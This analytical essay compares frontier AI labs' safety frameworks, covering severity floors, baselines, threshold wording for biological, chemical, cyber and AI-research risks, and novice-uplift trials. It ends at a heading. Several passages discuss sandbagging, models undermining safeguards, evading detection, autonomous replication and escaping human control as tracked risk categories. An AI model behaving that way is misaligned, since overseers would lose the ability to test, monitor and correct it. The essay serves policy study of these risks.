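A *severity floor* is the smallest harm that a framework counts as within its scope. OpenAI has two. The Preparedness Framework sets its floor at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements, includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident. OpenAI uses this definition for both "catastrophic" risks under California's law and "systemic" risks under the EU's AI Act.

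If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the legal minimum is 40 times lower than the Preparedness Framework's for deaths and 200 times lower for financial harm. Relative to the law, the framework therefore sets a higher threshold for financial harm than for deaths.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets no general numerical threshold for "catastrophic." It uses the word in its plain meaning, gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples, and leaves legal definitions to separate compliance documents. For novel chemical and biological weapons, its benchmark is an event at least comparable to COVID-19. However, Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition in line with California's when advising lawmakers in June. A law needs a threshold that regulators can check, while a company may want to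 reserve its most demanding process for the worst cases.

Suppose someone uses a model's advice to make a known chemical agent and releases it in a railway station. The attack kills 200 people, seriously injures a few hundred more and causes $300 million of damage. The table compares this attack and the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack with each floor. NotPetya caused an estimated $10 billion of damage, according to a figure Karnofsky cites.

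| Charter | Severity floor | Attack with 200 deaths | NotPetya, $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Below | Below |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion, from one incident | Above | Above |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | "Catastrophic" in its plain meaning | Probably below | Probably below |

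OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could still cover a model that made the station attack possible, despite the first row. The floor determines which subjects OpenAI tracks, and chemical weapons are already in a Tracked Category. A model that gave a novice enough help to make a known chemical weapon would cross the High threshold, however many people a particular attack killed. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons requires "serious potential for catastrophic damages", so whether the model crossed it would depend on what the chemical agent could have done in worse circumstances. The floor would matter most for a new subject. If the worst plausible result of a new capability were 200 deaths, OpenAI would not add it to its tracked list.

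Twenty attacks that each killed 30 people would cause 600 deaths, but no single attack would pass the figure of 50. The Frontier Governance Framework could still cover them, because its definition has the word "including" before the figures. The Preparedness Framework has no rule for adding attacks together, but its biology threat model refers to more frequent attacks, which suggests that OpenAI is considering total deaths. A charter should specify whether to count deaths per attack or in total, since one of the main effects of a widely available model could be more frequent moderate attacks.

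OpenAI tracks cybersecurity, although the NotPetya attack did only roughly a twentieth of the $200 billion in damage needed. The case for tracking it therefore rests on worse events, such as one person using a model to break into military or industrial systems. Karnofsky thinks AI could push annual cyber damage into the tens of billions of dollars if defenders fail to keep up, but he considers the case for very high damage weaker for cybersecurity than for some of his other tripwires.

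His own threshold combines size with likelihood. It requires either a "nontrivial" chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a "substantial" chance of more than $10 billion. He doesn't define either word, but if they meant 1% and 10%, the minimum expected damage would be $1 billion in both cases. This is better than a threshold based on size alone because a likely and fairly large harm can count as much as an unlikely and enormous one.

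### New compared with what

"Net new" depends on the baseline, the tools people are assumed to have without the model. OpenAI's five criteria give the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, as an example, and its High threshold for biology requires that baseline. Anthropic suggests a later baseline in its threshold for novel weapons, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Help that a 2023 model could already give would count as new for OpenAI but not for Anthropic. In biology the difference may be small, because the early studies of mock attack planning found no statistically significant benefit from a leading 2023 model.

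Both baselines are fixed. With a moving baseline, the lab instead compares a model with whatever is available at the time of testing. Fixed and moving baselines can give very different results. Suppose that 5% of novices could complete some dangerous task with the tools of 2021, and that a lab's rule covers any model that raises the success rate by at least 20 percentage points. The lab releases four models, and after each release equally capable tools become available to everyone.

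| Release | Novices who succeed | Gain over the 2021 tools | Gain over tools already available |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Second | 25% | 20 points | 10 points |
| Third | 35% | 30 points | 10 points |
| Fourth | 45% | 40 points | 10 points |

The rule covers the second model and every later one if the baseline is fixed, but none of them if the baseline moves, even though a novice's chance of success has risen ninefold.

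The moving baseline is useful because it measures what a release adds to existing tools. If the lab held back the fourth model, novices would still succeed 35% of the time, so the release adds only 10 percentage points. A lab that ignored this could give up useful products for a small reduction in risk. But novices reached 35% only because of earlier releases, and each of those could have been justified the same way. If several labs reason this way, each can truthfully describe its own contribution as small while the total keeps growing.

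OpenAI deals with this by keeping the baseline fixed and letting competition affect the safeguards. If another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but its own model still counts as dangerous. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic likewise promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models limit how much Anthropic adds to that risk.

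Meta's 2025 baseline was what an attacker could achieve with "existing tools and resources", with no exception for AI. Because Meta releases some models for anyone to download, one of its own releases could have made the next model look less novel under that wording. The 2026 version excludes general-purpose AI but still counts specialised tools, so better protein-design software would continue to raise the baseline.

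Fixed baselines also have drawbacks. A trial that compares a model with the tools of 2021 has to keep AI out of the control group's search results, which gets harder as search engines build it in. Almost any capable model now improves on what people had in 2021, so the "net new" criterion excludes little, and less each year. Labs then have to rely more on the other four criteria to narrow the list. A lab could report both comparisons, using the fixed baseline to decide whether a review is due and the moving baseline as evidence in that review.

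### The second list

The filter's biggest weakness is that it can exclude a severe, plausible and new capability because nobody knows how to test for it. Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, is especially difficult to test for because a model that is good at it could hide that ability along with its skill in biology or cybersecurity.

The labs' reply is to keep a second list of capabilities under study. OpenAI has five Research Categories:

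- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction
- sandbagging
- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model survives, copies itself and acquires resources
- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological capability

OpenAI's duties for its Research Categories are mostly to do research. It undertakes to develop the threat models, work on better tests and publish summaries where feasible. It also reviews each category periodically and sends the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which considers whether to recommend changes to the framework. None of this has a deadline. Research Categories have no High or Critical thresholds, so a finding in one of them doesn't automatically hold up a release.

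Some of the entries require more when a model is already dangerous in another way. If a model reaches High or Critical in any Tracked Category, the entry for long-range autonomy calls for a report on safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. Astra met that condition because OpenAI designated it Critical in cybersecurity under this framework. The entry for undermining safeguards similarly requires OpenAI's case for its protections to hold up against the capabilities the model has shown. For sandbagging, testers must either find a method that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability, which could affect a determination in any category. However, OpenAI lists all these measures under the heading "Potential response", which leaves some doubt about how binding they are.

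The nuclear entry is vaguer. OpenAI would strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government, but it doesn't specify what finding would lead it to do so. In the meantime, it trains models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons and tests whether they refuse, but these tests don't measure the underlying capability.

Meta has a similar list of "emerging" outcomes, with weaker commitments. It promises to keep talking to experts about whether and how to test for nuclear and radiological risks. It leaves these risks off its main list because the bottleneck is access to materials and an AI model mainly provides information, which is a different reason from OpenAI's. Another entry covers physical autonomy, such as a model directing a swarm of drones to injure people. Meta suggests that it might first check whether a model can fly a simulated drone from down the street to a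 particular piece of furniture in a house. A model that failed would probably be unable to do much harm with real drones. Meta doesn't commit to running this test, or to doing anything further if a model passes.

The list also includes a gradual loss of human oversight, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they lose the skill to supervise it. This loss might well be irreversible, so Meta's criteria wouldn't exclude it just for being slow. It is left off the main list because there are no good tests for it, and the people who would have to notice the problem are the ones losing the skill to do so.

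A second list would be more useful if each entry had an owner, a date for the next decision and a default rule for models released before then. For nuclear capability, the default might be to consult government specialists whenever a model makes a large advance in physics and engineering. The lab could follow such a rule without a finished test.

Anthropic's policy has no general filter like OpenAI's, but each Risk Report must explain how Anthropic chose which catastrophic risks to assess, and must cover at least the threats named in the policy. One of those threats is AI that automates or dramatically accelerates research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests models only on AI research, because it is easier to assess than the other fields and probably suits the models' current strengths. The threshold still covers the other fields,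 so a model that improved quickly at weapons research but remained ordinary at AI research could cross it without the tests detecting it.

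## Threshold wording for biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI research

A lab has to write a threshold for each capability it chooses to watch. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores to do this. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly describe the effects a model could have, and staff later decide whether a particular model fits the description. Changing a few words in the description can put the same model above or below the threshold.

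### The parts of a threshold sentence

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" assistance is help that person would not have had with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The next column of OpenAI's table lists the harm as more frequent terror attacks by non-state groups.

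Changing any part of the wording makes the threshold predictably harder or easier for a model to reach. Specifying a less skilled actor makes it harder, because the model has to supply more of the knowledge. A longer task, a larger harm or a stronger verb ("replace" instead of "help") also makes it harder, while an older baseline makes it easier.

| Threshold | Actor | Help | Task | Baseline | Harm |
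|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | Novice | "Meaningful" assistance | Create a known threat | Tools of 2021 | More frequent terror attacks |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry | Expert, or nobody | Enables the expert, or does all the work | Develop a novel threat, or make a regulated or novel biological one | None | Possibly millions of deaths |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Person or group with, say, science degrees | "Significantly help" | Create or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | None | "Catastrophic" damage |
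| Anthropic, novel weapons | Well-resourced team | Substitutes for a rare specialist | Everything from design to release | Best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI, High, cybersecurity | None | Removes bottlenecks | Scale up cyber operations | "Existing" bottlenecks | More and larger attacks |
| OpenAI, Critical, AI research | The model | Causes the improvement | Produce a new generation of model | Pace of 2024 | Risks outrun oversight |

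Where the table shows a gap, reviewers have to supply the missing part of the threshold themselves. For example, Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons has no baseline for comparison. A model could help a chemistry graduate much more than a textbook would but only slightly more than last year's models, so two reviewers could reach opposite answers without either misreading the threshold.

### Biology and chemistry at OpenAI

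OpenAI's High threshold concerns models that can help a novice create a known threat. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to a new "CDC Class A" agent. (The top category used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention includes anthrax and smallpox.) A model also reaches Critical if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. This second criterion covers existing regulated agents as well as novel ones.

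The second route covers only biological threats. A model that ran an automated laboratory and made a known nerve agent by itself would probably be rated High, because a novice could use it. On a literal reading it would not be Critical, because a known nerve agent is neither biological nor novel. OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, which may explain the wording, but it doesn't say whether it left chemistry out on purpose.

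OpenAI names two of the four possible combinations of actor and threat: a novice making something known and an expert making something new. A model that let a novice make something new would presumably help an expert do so too, so the Critical threshold would cover it. The remaining case is an expert who uses a model to make a known weapon faster or with fewer colleagues. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 puts help that lowers barriers for experts in the lowest of its three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This is defensible because an expert could often make a known agent without the model, but people with the relevant training are also the most likely to succeed, and a large reduction in the time and staff they need could matter more than modest help to a novice.

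Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical wording almost exactly. The new material is in Tier 1 and in the examples. A Tier 1 model can still give step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and troubleshoot common failures without prompting. Tier 2 begins where the model's help resembles talking to a subject expert, gives a non-specialist information that would be hard to get from the open internet or manuals, and supports accurate troubleshooting. A detailed protocol is therefore not enough for Tier 2, which fits the evidence that writing a protocol and carrying it out are different tasks. The examples make the baseline unclear, though, because Tier 2 compares the model with the tools of 2021, while its example compares it with the internet and manuals and gives no date.

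The tiers' heading also includes "nuclear" and "radiological", but the Tier 2 description mentions only biological and chemical threats. A reader who saw only the heading could assume that OpenAI had a working nuclear threshold.

### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic's lower threshold resembles OpenAI's High threshold. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy describes AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science or engineering degrees, to create or obtain chemical or biological weapons and deploy them. OpenAI's wording covers only creation. Anthropic's also includes help with buying or stealing a weapon. Because it adds deployment, however, a model that could help someone make an agent but not release it would not clearly qualify.

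Staff seem to work with a shorter version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls this level CB-1 and summarizes it as meaningfully helping someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon. The summary omits "obtain" and "deploy". If evaluators test against it, they are using a threshold closer to OpenAI's than to the one in Anthropic's own policy. That threshold is probably more cautious, since evidence about synthesis is enough to meet it, but the summary and the policy should match.

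The higher threshold, CB-2, covers novel weapons, and Anthropic has changed its wording repeatedly. In March 2025 it applied to models that could substantially improve the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the state programmes with a broader class of attackers. Version 3.3, effective 26 May 2026, rewrote nearly all of the threshold's wording, and version 3.4 kept the new wording.

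| Part | Anthropic, version 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic, since version 3.3, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "Threat actors", for example moderately resourced teams backed by experts | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| Help | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier |
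| Task | Create or obtain weapons, and deploy them | Complete the whole path: design, validation, formulation and dissemination |
| Baseline | None | Would otherwise need one of a few hundred leading specialists, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Harm | "Far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

In its public log, Anthropic explains the revision only by saying it was meant "to better track the threat model of concern".

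Most of the changes narrow the threshold. A model that halved the time a team needed could count as a significant help under the old wording, even if the team already employed a leading specialist. It doesn't count under the new wording, because the team isn't missing a specialist for the model to replace. A model that was excellent at designing an agent but couldn't help with formulating or spreading it would no longer count either, since the team has to complete every step. Nor would help with obtaining a weapon that somebody else had developed.

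By contrast, the May wording requires less harm, which makes the threshold easier to reach. It covers a weapon capable of causing another COVID-19, which was too small for the February wording. The May wording also assumes a team with more money and better scientists, which makes the threshold a little easier to reach because such a team needs less help from the model. This second change may make little difference, however, because the February text named its moderately resourced team only as an example.

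Two invented cases show how the revision works. Team A includes a world-class virologist and wants to build something far worse than COVID-19, and a model cuts its work from four years to two. Team B has money and good young scientists but no such specialist, and could build something about as bad as COVID-19 only with the model. The February threshold probably covers the model because of Team A but not Team B, while the May threshold covers it because of Team B but not Team A.

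In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator thezvi (2026) accepts that replacing scarce expertise is a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one. The worry seems right, because the new sentence assumes that expertise is the primary barrier, and that could stop being true. For instance, a model might let a team of ordinary scientists generate and screen thousands of designs and reach a dangerous result by a route no specialist would have taken. Staff would have to interpret "substitute" loosely to cover that case.

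The new wording is better for testers because they can at least ask whether a team with the model does as well as a team with the specialist, whereas "significantly help" sets no clear threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes an exercise from Anthropic's November system card whose results look different under each wording. Expert teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on proxy tasks, and graders estimated that reproducing their reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, which sounds like significant help. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which doesn't sound like a substitute for a world-leading specialist. As thezvi also complains, Anthropic hasn't explained what higher score would have been enough. Even with the new wording, the people who read the results must still judge what counts as a pass.

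### OpenAI's cyber tiers

For cyber offense, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework again has three tiers. Tier 1 covers help equivalent to what public resources provide, and "material technical assistance" to active operations that use known attack methods. Tier 1 help can still be harmful, since the examples include coordinated campaigns against several organizations and advice that helps a campaign last longer.

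Tier 2 begins when a model gives small organizations a substantial boost by removing the bottlenecks that keep attacks from scaling. OpenAI's two examples are automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets and automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities. OpenAI introduces these with "including", so a model that removed some other bottleneck, such as the labour of tricking thousands of employees into revealing their passwords, could also qualify.

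Tier 3 also has two criteria, and a model needs to meet only one. The first is that the model, with tools, can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of all severity levels in many hardened and critical real-world systems without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out a novel strategy for attacking hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

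Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework, but Tier 2 mentions small organizations, while High names no actor. On a literal reading, a model that removed bottlenecks for a state intelligence agency but was too expensive or complicated for a small group would be High but not Tier 2. It would be odd for OpenAI to intend this, since it wrote the tiers for laws with a much lower minimum severity. More likely, somebody added the mention of small organizations to make the tier concrete and narrowed it by accident.

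The examples beside Tier 2 cause a similar problem because they include technical novelty, long stealthy campaigns and consistent operations, none of which appears in the tier's description. A reviewer who treats the examples as requirements will apply a noticeably higher threshold than one who treats them as illustrations.

Whether a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold depends largely on how testers interpret "reasonably hardened" and "operationally relevant". OpenAI defines neither phrase beside the threshold or in the tier table. Almost everybody would agree that a home router with its factory password is not reasonably hardened and that a bank's payment system is. A mid-sized company that installs updates monthly and requires two-factor logins is harder to classify, and it matters more because a great many real organizations resemble it. If testers count such companies as reasonably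 hardened, a model that can break into them from start to finish is High; otherwise, it may still be below the threshold.

The standard also moves as defenders get better tools. Mozilla has spent the year using successive Claude models to harden its Firefox browser. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes a Mozilla engineer who says that each round left fewer and subtler bugs, and that Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled its predecessor's bug-finding results. A browser that was reasonably hardened in April 2025, when OpenAI wrote the phrase, might look neglected by late 2026. If "reasonably" means reasonable at the time of the test, models can improve every year without getting closer to the threshold, just as they can with a moving baseline.

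"Operationally relevant" presumably means that an attacker could reach the flaw in software people actually run and gain something worthwhile from it. Ordinary benchmarks don't measure this. In Anthropic's test of whether models can rediscover 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, but the test covers only discovery. OpenAI's phrase also requires exploitation, and somebody would still have to decide which flaws were worth an attacker's time. Severity ratings would be a start. Partners in Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme for defenders, found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, and Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software. More than 33,000 are rated critical or high, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). But a severe flaw in a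 program nobody uses may be operationally irrelevant, and attackers often chain together several minor ones.

A lab could settle most of this in an appendix that gives the configuration of a few reference targets, with a date. The appendix could also define a flaw as relevant if exploiting it on a default installation gives the attacker control or access to data. These definitions would be somewhat arbitrary, but they would stop the people who run a test from choosing, perhaps without noticing, how hard the threshold is to reach.

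The Critical threshold is also loosely worded. The first route requires "many" systems, and it isn't clear whether three would be enough. Under the second, a single attack could be enough if the strategy is novel. A model that broke into a well-defended bank by skilfully combining familiar techniques might therefore meet neither, even though the bank would lose just as much as in a novel attack. OpenAI stresses novelty because defenders can't predict novel operations. This distinction matters because the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI has already had to apply it to its Astra model.

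### Cyber capability at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold. Its table has four rows, covering two kinds of weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic addresses cyber offense in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California's law and which sorts models into tiers. The system cards also report cyber tests in a separate section from the scaling policy evaluations.

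A large jump in hacking skill can change how Anthropic releases a model without crossing a threshold in its main charter. In September 2026, Anthropic described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released, and it gave Fable 5.1's filters a wider safety margin for that reason. This gradual approach lets staff tighten the filters without waiting for a formal finding, but outsiders can't tell in advance what level of skill would lead to what restriction.

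Anthropic does have published lines for cybersecurity, but they divide users and kinds of work. Fable, the generally available version, blocks penetration testing (authorized attacks to find weaknesses) and the writing of exploits. Verified organizations can apply for one of three levels of access:

- *Defense Access* covers investigating incidents, analyzing malware, and finding and confirming vulnerabilities.
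- *Red Team Access* adds penetration testing and simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test.
- *Specialized Access* is for a small group authorized to test systems such as power grids and flight software. Anthropic reviews these applicants together with the US government.

Anthropic tested the access levels by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage hacking challenges, five times each, under each of three access settings. Without any special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46, and the model succeeded in the other four. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model succeeded in 34. Because the underlying model was the same each time, a capability threshold would classify it the same way in all three settings, even though the access rules led to different results.

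Critics can fairly ask why Anthropic's main policy doesn't cover cyber as well. thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them there in practice. A lab could use both approaches, with a threshold to decide when the whole company must review its precautions and access levels to decide what each customer may do.

Google DeepMind's main framework includes cyber capability among the subjects with a Critical Capability Level. Because these levels depend on the risk of severe harm, staff have to estimate how much damage people could do with the model, including how many attackers would use it and how well defenders would cope. OpenAI's staff have to decide whether the model can perform a specified task, which is easier to test. Estimating damage addresses the potential harm more directly and doesn't exempt a dangerous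 model just because its attacks aren't new, but two competent analysts could reach estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

### OpenAI's one-fifth test for AI research

The threat model for AI research has no attacker, so the "actor" is the lab itself, and the thresholds mostly measure speed.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold when its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline. This is hard to measure because researchers hired after 2024 have no baseline at OpenAI from that year, and the others would struggle to say what they could now do without tools they use every day.

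OpenAI defines Critical as a model's ability to improve itself recursively, and gives two indicators of it. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), with that pace sustained for several months.

Four weeks at five times the speed implies about 20 weeks per generation in 2024. If "several months" means 16 weeks, the lab would have gone through four generations, or 80 weeks of progress at the 2024 pace, before it could confirm the lagging indicator. By then the models in use could be far more capable than the one that started the acceleration. The leading indicator is meant to give an earlier warning, but where OpenAI states the threshold, it doesn't specify which research tasks an agent would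 have to do better than people, or by how much.

The newer tiers don't solve this. The Frontier Governance Framework treats self-improvement as part of loss of control and has no speed test. A Tier 2 model is broadly equivalent to a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. A Tier 3 model surpasses the most expert humans on most complex projects and is so stealthy that monitoring can't rule out that it is escaping control. It is unclear how to classify a model that is a superb researcher but doesn't try to hide anything and would be bad at it, even though such a model could still produce rapid acceleration. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the risks related to self-improvement.

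### Anthropic's doubling test and its revisions

Anthropic has rewritten its AI research threshold three times in 2026.

| Version | Test |
|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: fully automate entry-level AI research, or dramatically accelerate the rate of effective scaling |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The doubling refers to progress in AI capabilities overall, and not to researchers' productivity |
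| 3.4, July 2026 | Steady or slowing progress doesn't count, however much AI contributes to it |

The April change came after readers pointed out that the February wording could refer to either researchers' productivity or the lab's progress. Anthropic said it had always meant progress. A lab could double its researchers' productivity without doubling its progress. If each researcher designs twice as many experiments but the company has no more chips to run them on, the extra experiments have to wait.

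Models can meet the current version of the threshold in two ways. The first is to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. For example, if the research staff hypothetically cost $1 billion a year, a model that did all their work for $4 billion would qualify, but one that did 95% of it would not, however cheap it was.

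The second route is a dramatic acceleration in the pace of progress. Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in overall AI capabilities at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. That rate must also be double the fastest extended progress it has seen without such contributions, measured over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automated research or engineering, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

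A footnote explains doubling with an example. If a lab normally triples both its compute and the efficiency of its algorithms in a year, its "effective scale-up" is 3 × 3 = 9, as if it had nine times as much compute and the old algorithms. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one. The second year's growth multiplies the first year's, so the result is 9 × 9 = 81, not 2 × 9 = 18.

Progress at *r* times the normal rate gives a scale-up of 9^*r* in a year, which is 27-fold at 1.5 times the normal rate and about 65-fold at 1.9 times. The 65-fold scale-up is about 20% less than the 81-fold scale-up at the doubled rate, but the rate of progress is only 5% lower. Comparing exponents is therefore the right way to judge how close a lab is to the threshold.

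In this example, doubling the overall rate of progress means tripling the rate of algorithmic progress, the part that automated research most directly affects. If compute still grows threefold, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27 to reach 81. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, the lab would need three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

The July revision addressed whether AI crosses the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown from other causes. Suppose good ideas are getting harder to find, so a lab would manage only a threefold scale-up this year without AI tools, but with them it manages a ninefold one, the same as before. AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what would have happened otherwise, but progress is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic says this doesn't cross the threshold, because the slowdown from other causes might keep cancelling out the acceleration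 from AI. The threshold is meant to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", which Anthropic admits has proved difficult to operationalize.

This answer is coherent, but a threshold that measures only acceleration won't register how well people understand the research. In the example, half of the lab's progress depends on AI (on the same logarithmic scale), and human researchers might already find much of the work hard to follow. Anthropic suggests in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with lighter requirements. The share of research that people no longer check closely would be a good candidate.

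On Anthropic's scale, OpenAI's lagging indicator requires much faster progress. If a normal year brings a 9-fold scale-up, a full year at five times the normal rate would bring 9^5, or about 59,000-fold. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI counts model generations, uses 2024 as its baseline and asks for only several months. Even so, a lab could be well past Anthropic's doubling but far short of OpenAI's fivefold pace, so two companies in the same position could truthfully give opposite answers about whether they had reached their top threshold for AI research.

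In practice, the most important word has been "expect". Benchmark results describe models that the lab has already built, so by the time a trend shows acceleration, the research behind it is over. Zinner (2026) argues in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that waiting for such results could make a safety decision lag behind the work it is meant to govern. In November 2026, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Outsiders can't easily check a forecast, however. As Zinner points out, the filing doesn't identify the models, the size of the acceleration or the date, and Anthropic has withheld some of its forecasts as confidential. OpenAI's lagging indicator would be easier to verify, but only after the acceleration it is meant to detect had gone on for months.

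The wording may change again soon. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is considering another policy update to preserve human control over frontier model development.

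## Cases where it is unclear whether the definition applies

Some cases will be unclear however carefully a lab words its thresholds. Staff may not know whether a model has the capability, because tests measure it only indirectly. Even when they are sure it does, they may be unable to tell whether a particular request is harmful, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker can need the same answer. Better tests reduce doubt about the model's capability but do little to show which requests come from attackers.

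### Quick tests and deeper studies

Labs can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they rely on *proxy tests*, harmless tasks that need a similar skill, such as troubleshooting ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework starts with automated tests that OpenAI can run often. Each has an *indicative threshold*, a score set in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. A worrying score can lead to a "deep dive", which might involve experts trying to get dangerous help from the model, a laboratory study, or an assessment by an outside organization.

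Fixing the score in advance stops a team from deciding, after it sees the result, that the result isn't so bad. But the proxy may still be poor, and even a good proxy gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. A model that completes a task it hasn't seen before has the ability, but a model may fail because the testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools.

*Elicitation* is the effort testers make to draw out everything a model can do, and small omissions can affect the results. Suppose a model succeeds at a task once in every ten attempts. A test that allows one attempt gives a score of 10%, but a user who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success. If the user can recognize the good answer, 65% is closer to the real danger. Some of the 2024 tests that Anthropic later found inadequate omitted basic elicitation techniques, including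 taking the best of several attempts.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of one of Anthropic's biology findings, raises a similar concern about a 2026 test in which the model had to design RNA sequences. Anthropic gave the model a graphics processor, two hours of tool use and one million tokens, worth about $50. Human participants could spend two to three hours on the task, and Anthropic pays scientists in this field roughly $150 to $250 an hour. The reviewers estimate that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. A bigger budget might not have changed the model's score, but Anthropic could check by plotting score against budget to see whether it levels off.

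### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial that CSIS cites, which is the best public evidence on whether models help beginners with practical biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modeled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions and no human guidance beyond safety training and a short course on using AI. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

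Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%). The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

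Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but when a task required them to choose genetic sequences and materials, the models often got these wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Only nine participants finished the whole workflow, too few for the trial to detect a moderate effect on it. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The trial is good evidence against a huge effect in mid-2025 and weak evidence about anything smaller. It also measured what novices got out of the models, which suits a threshold about novices but provides little evidence of what an expert could get.

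Results from computer-based tasks are more alarming. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of such tasks related to biosecurity. The novices with models did better, and they also outperformed experts. Tasks like these are better suited to an indicative threshold than to a final judgment about practical work.

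### Amazon's cut-offs

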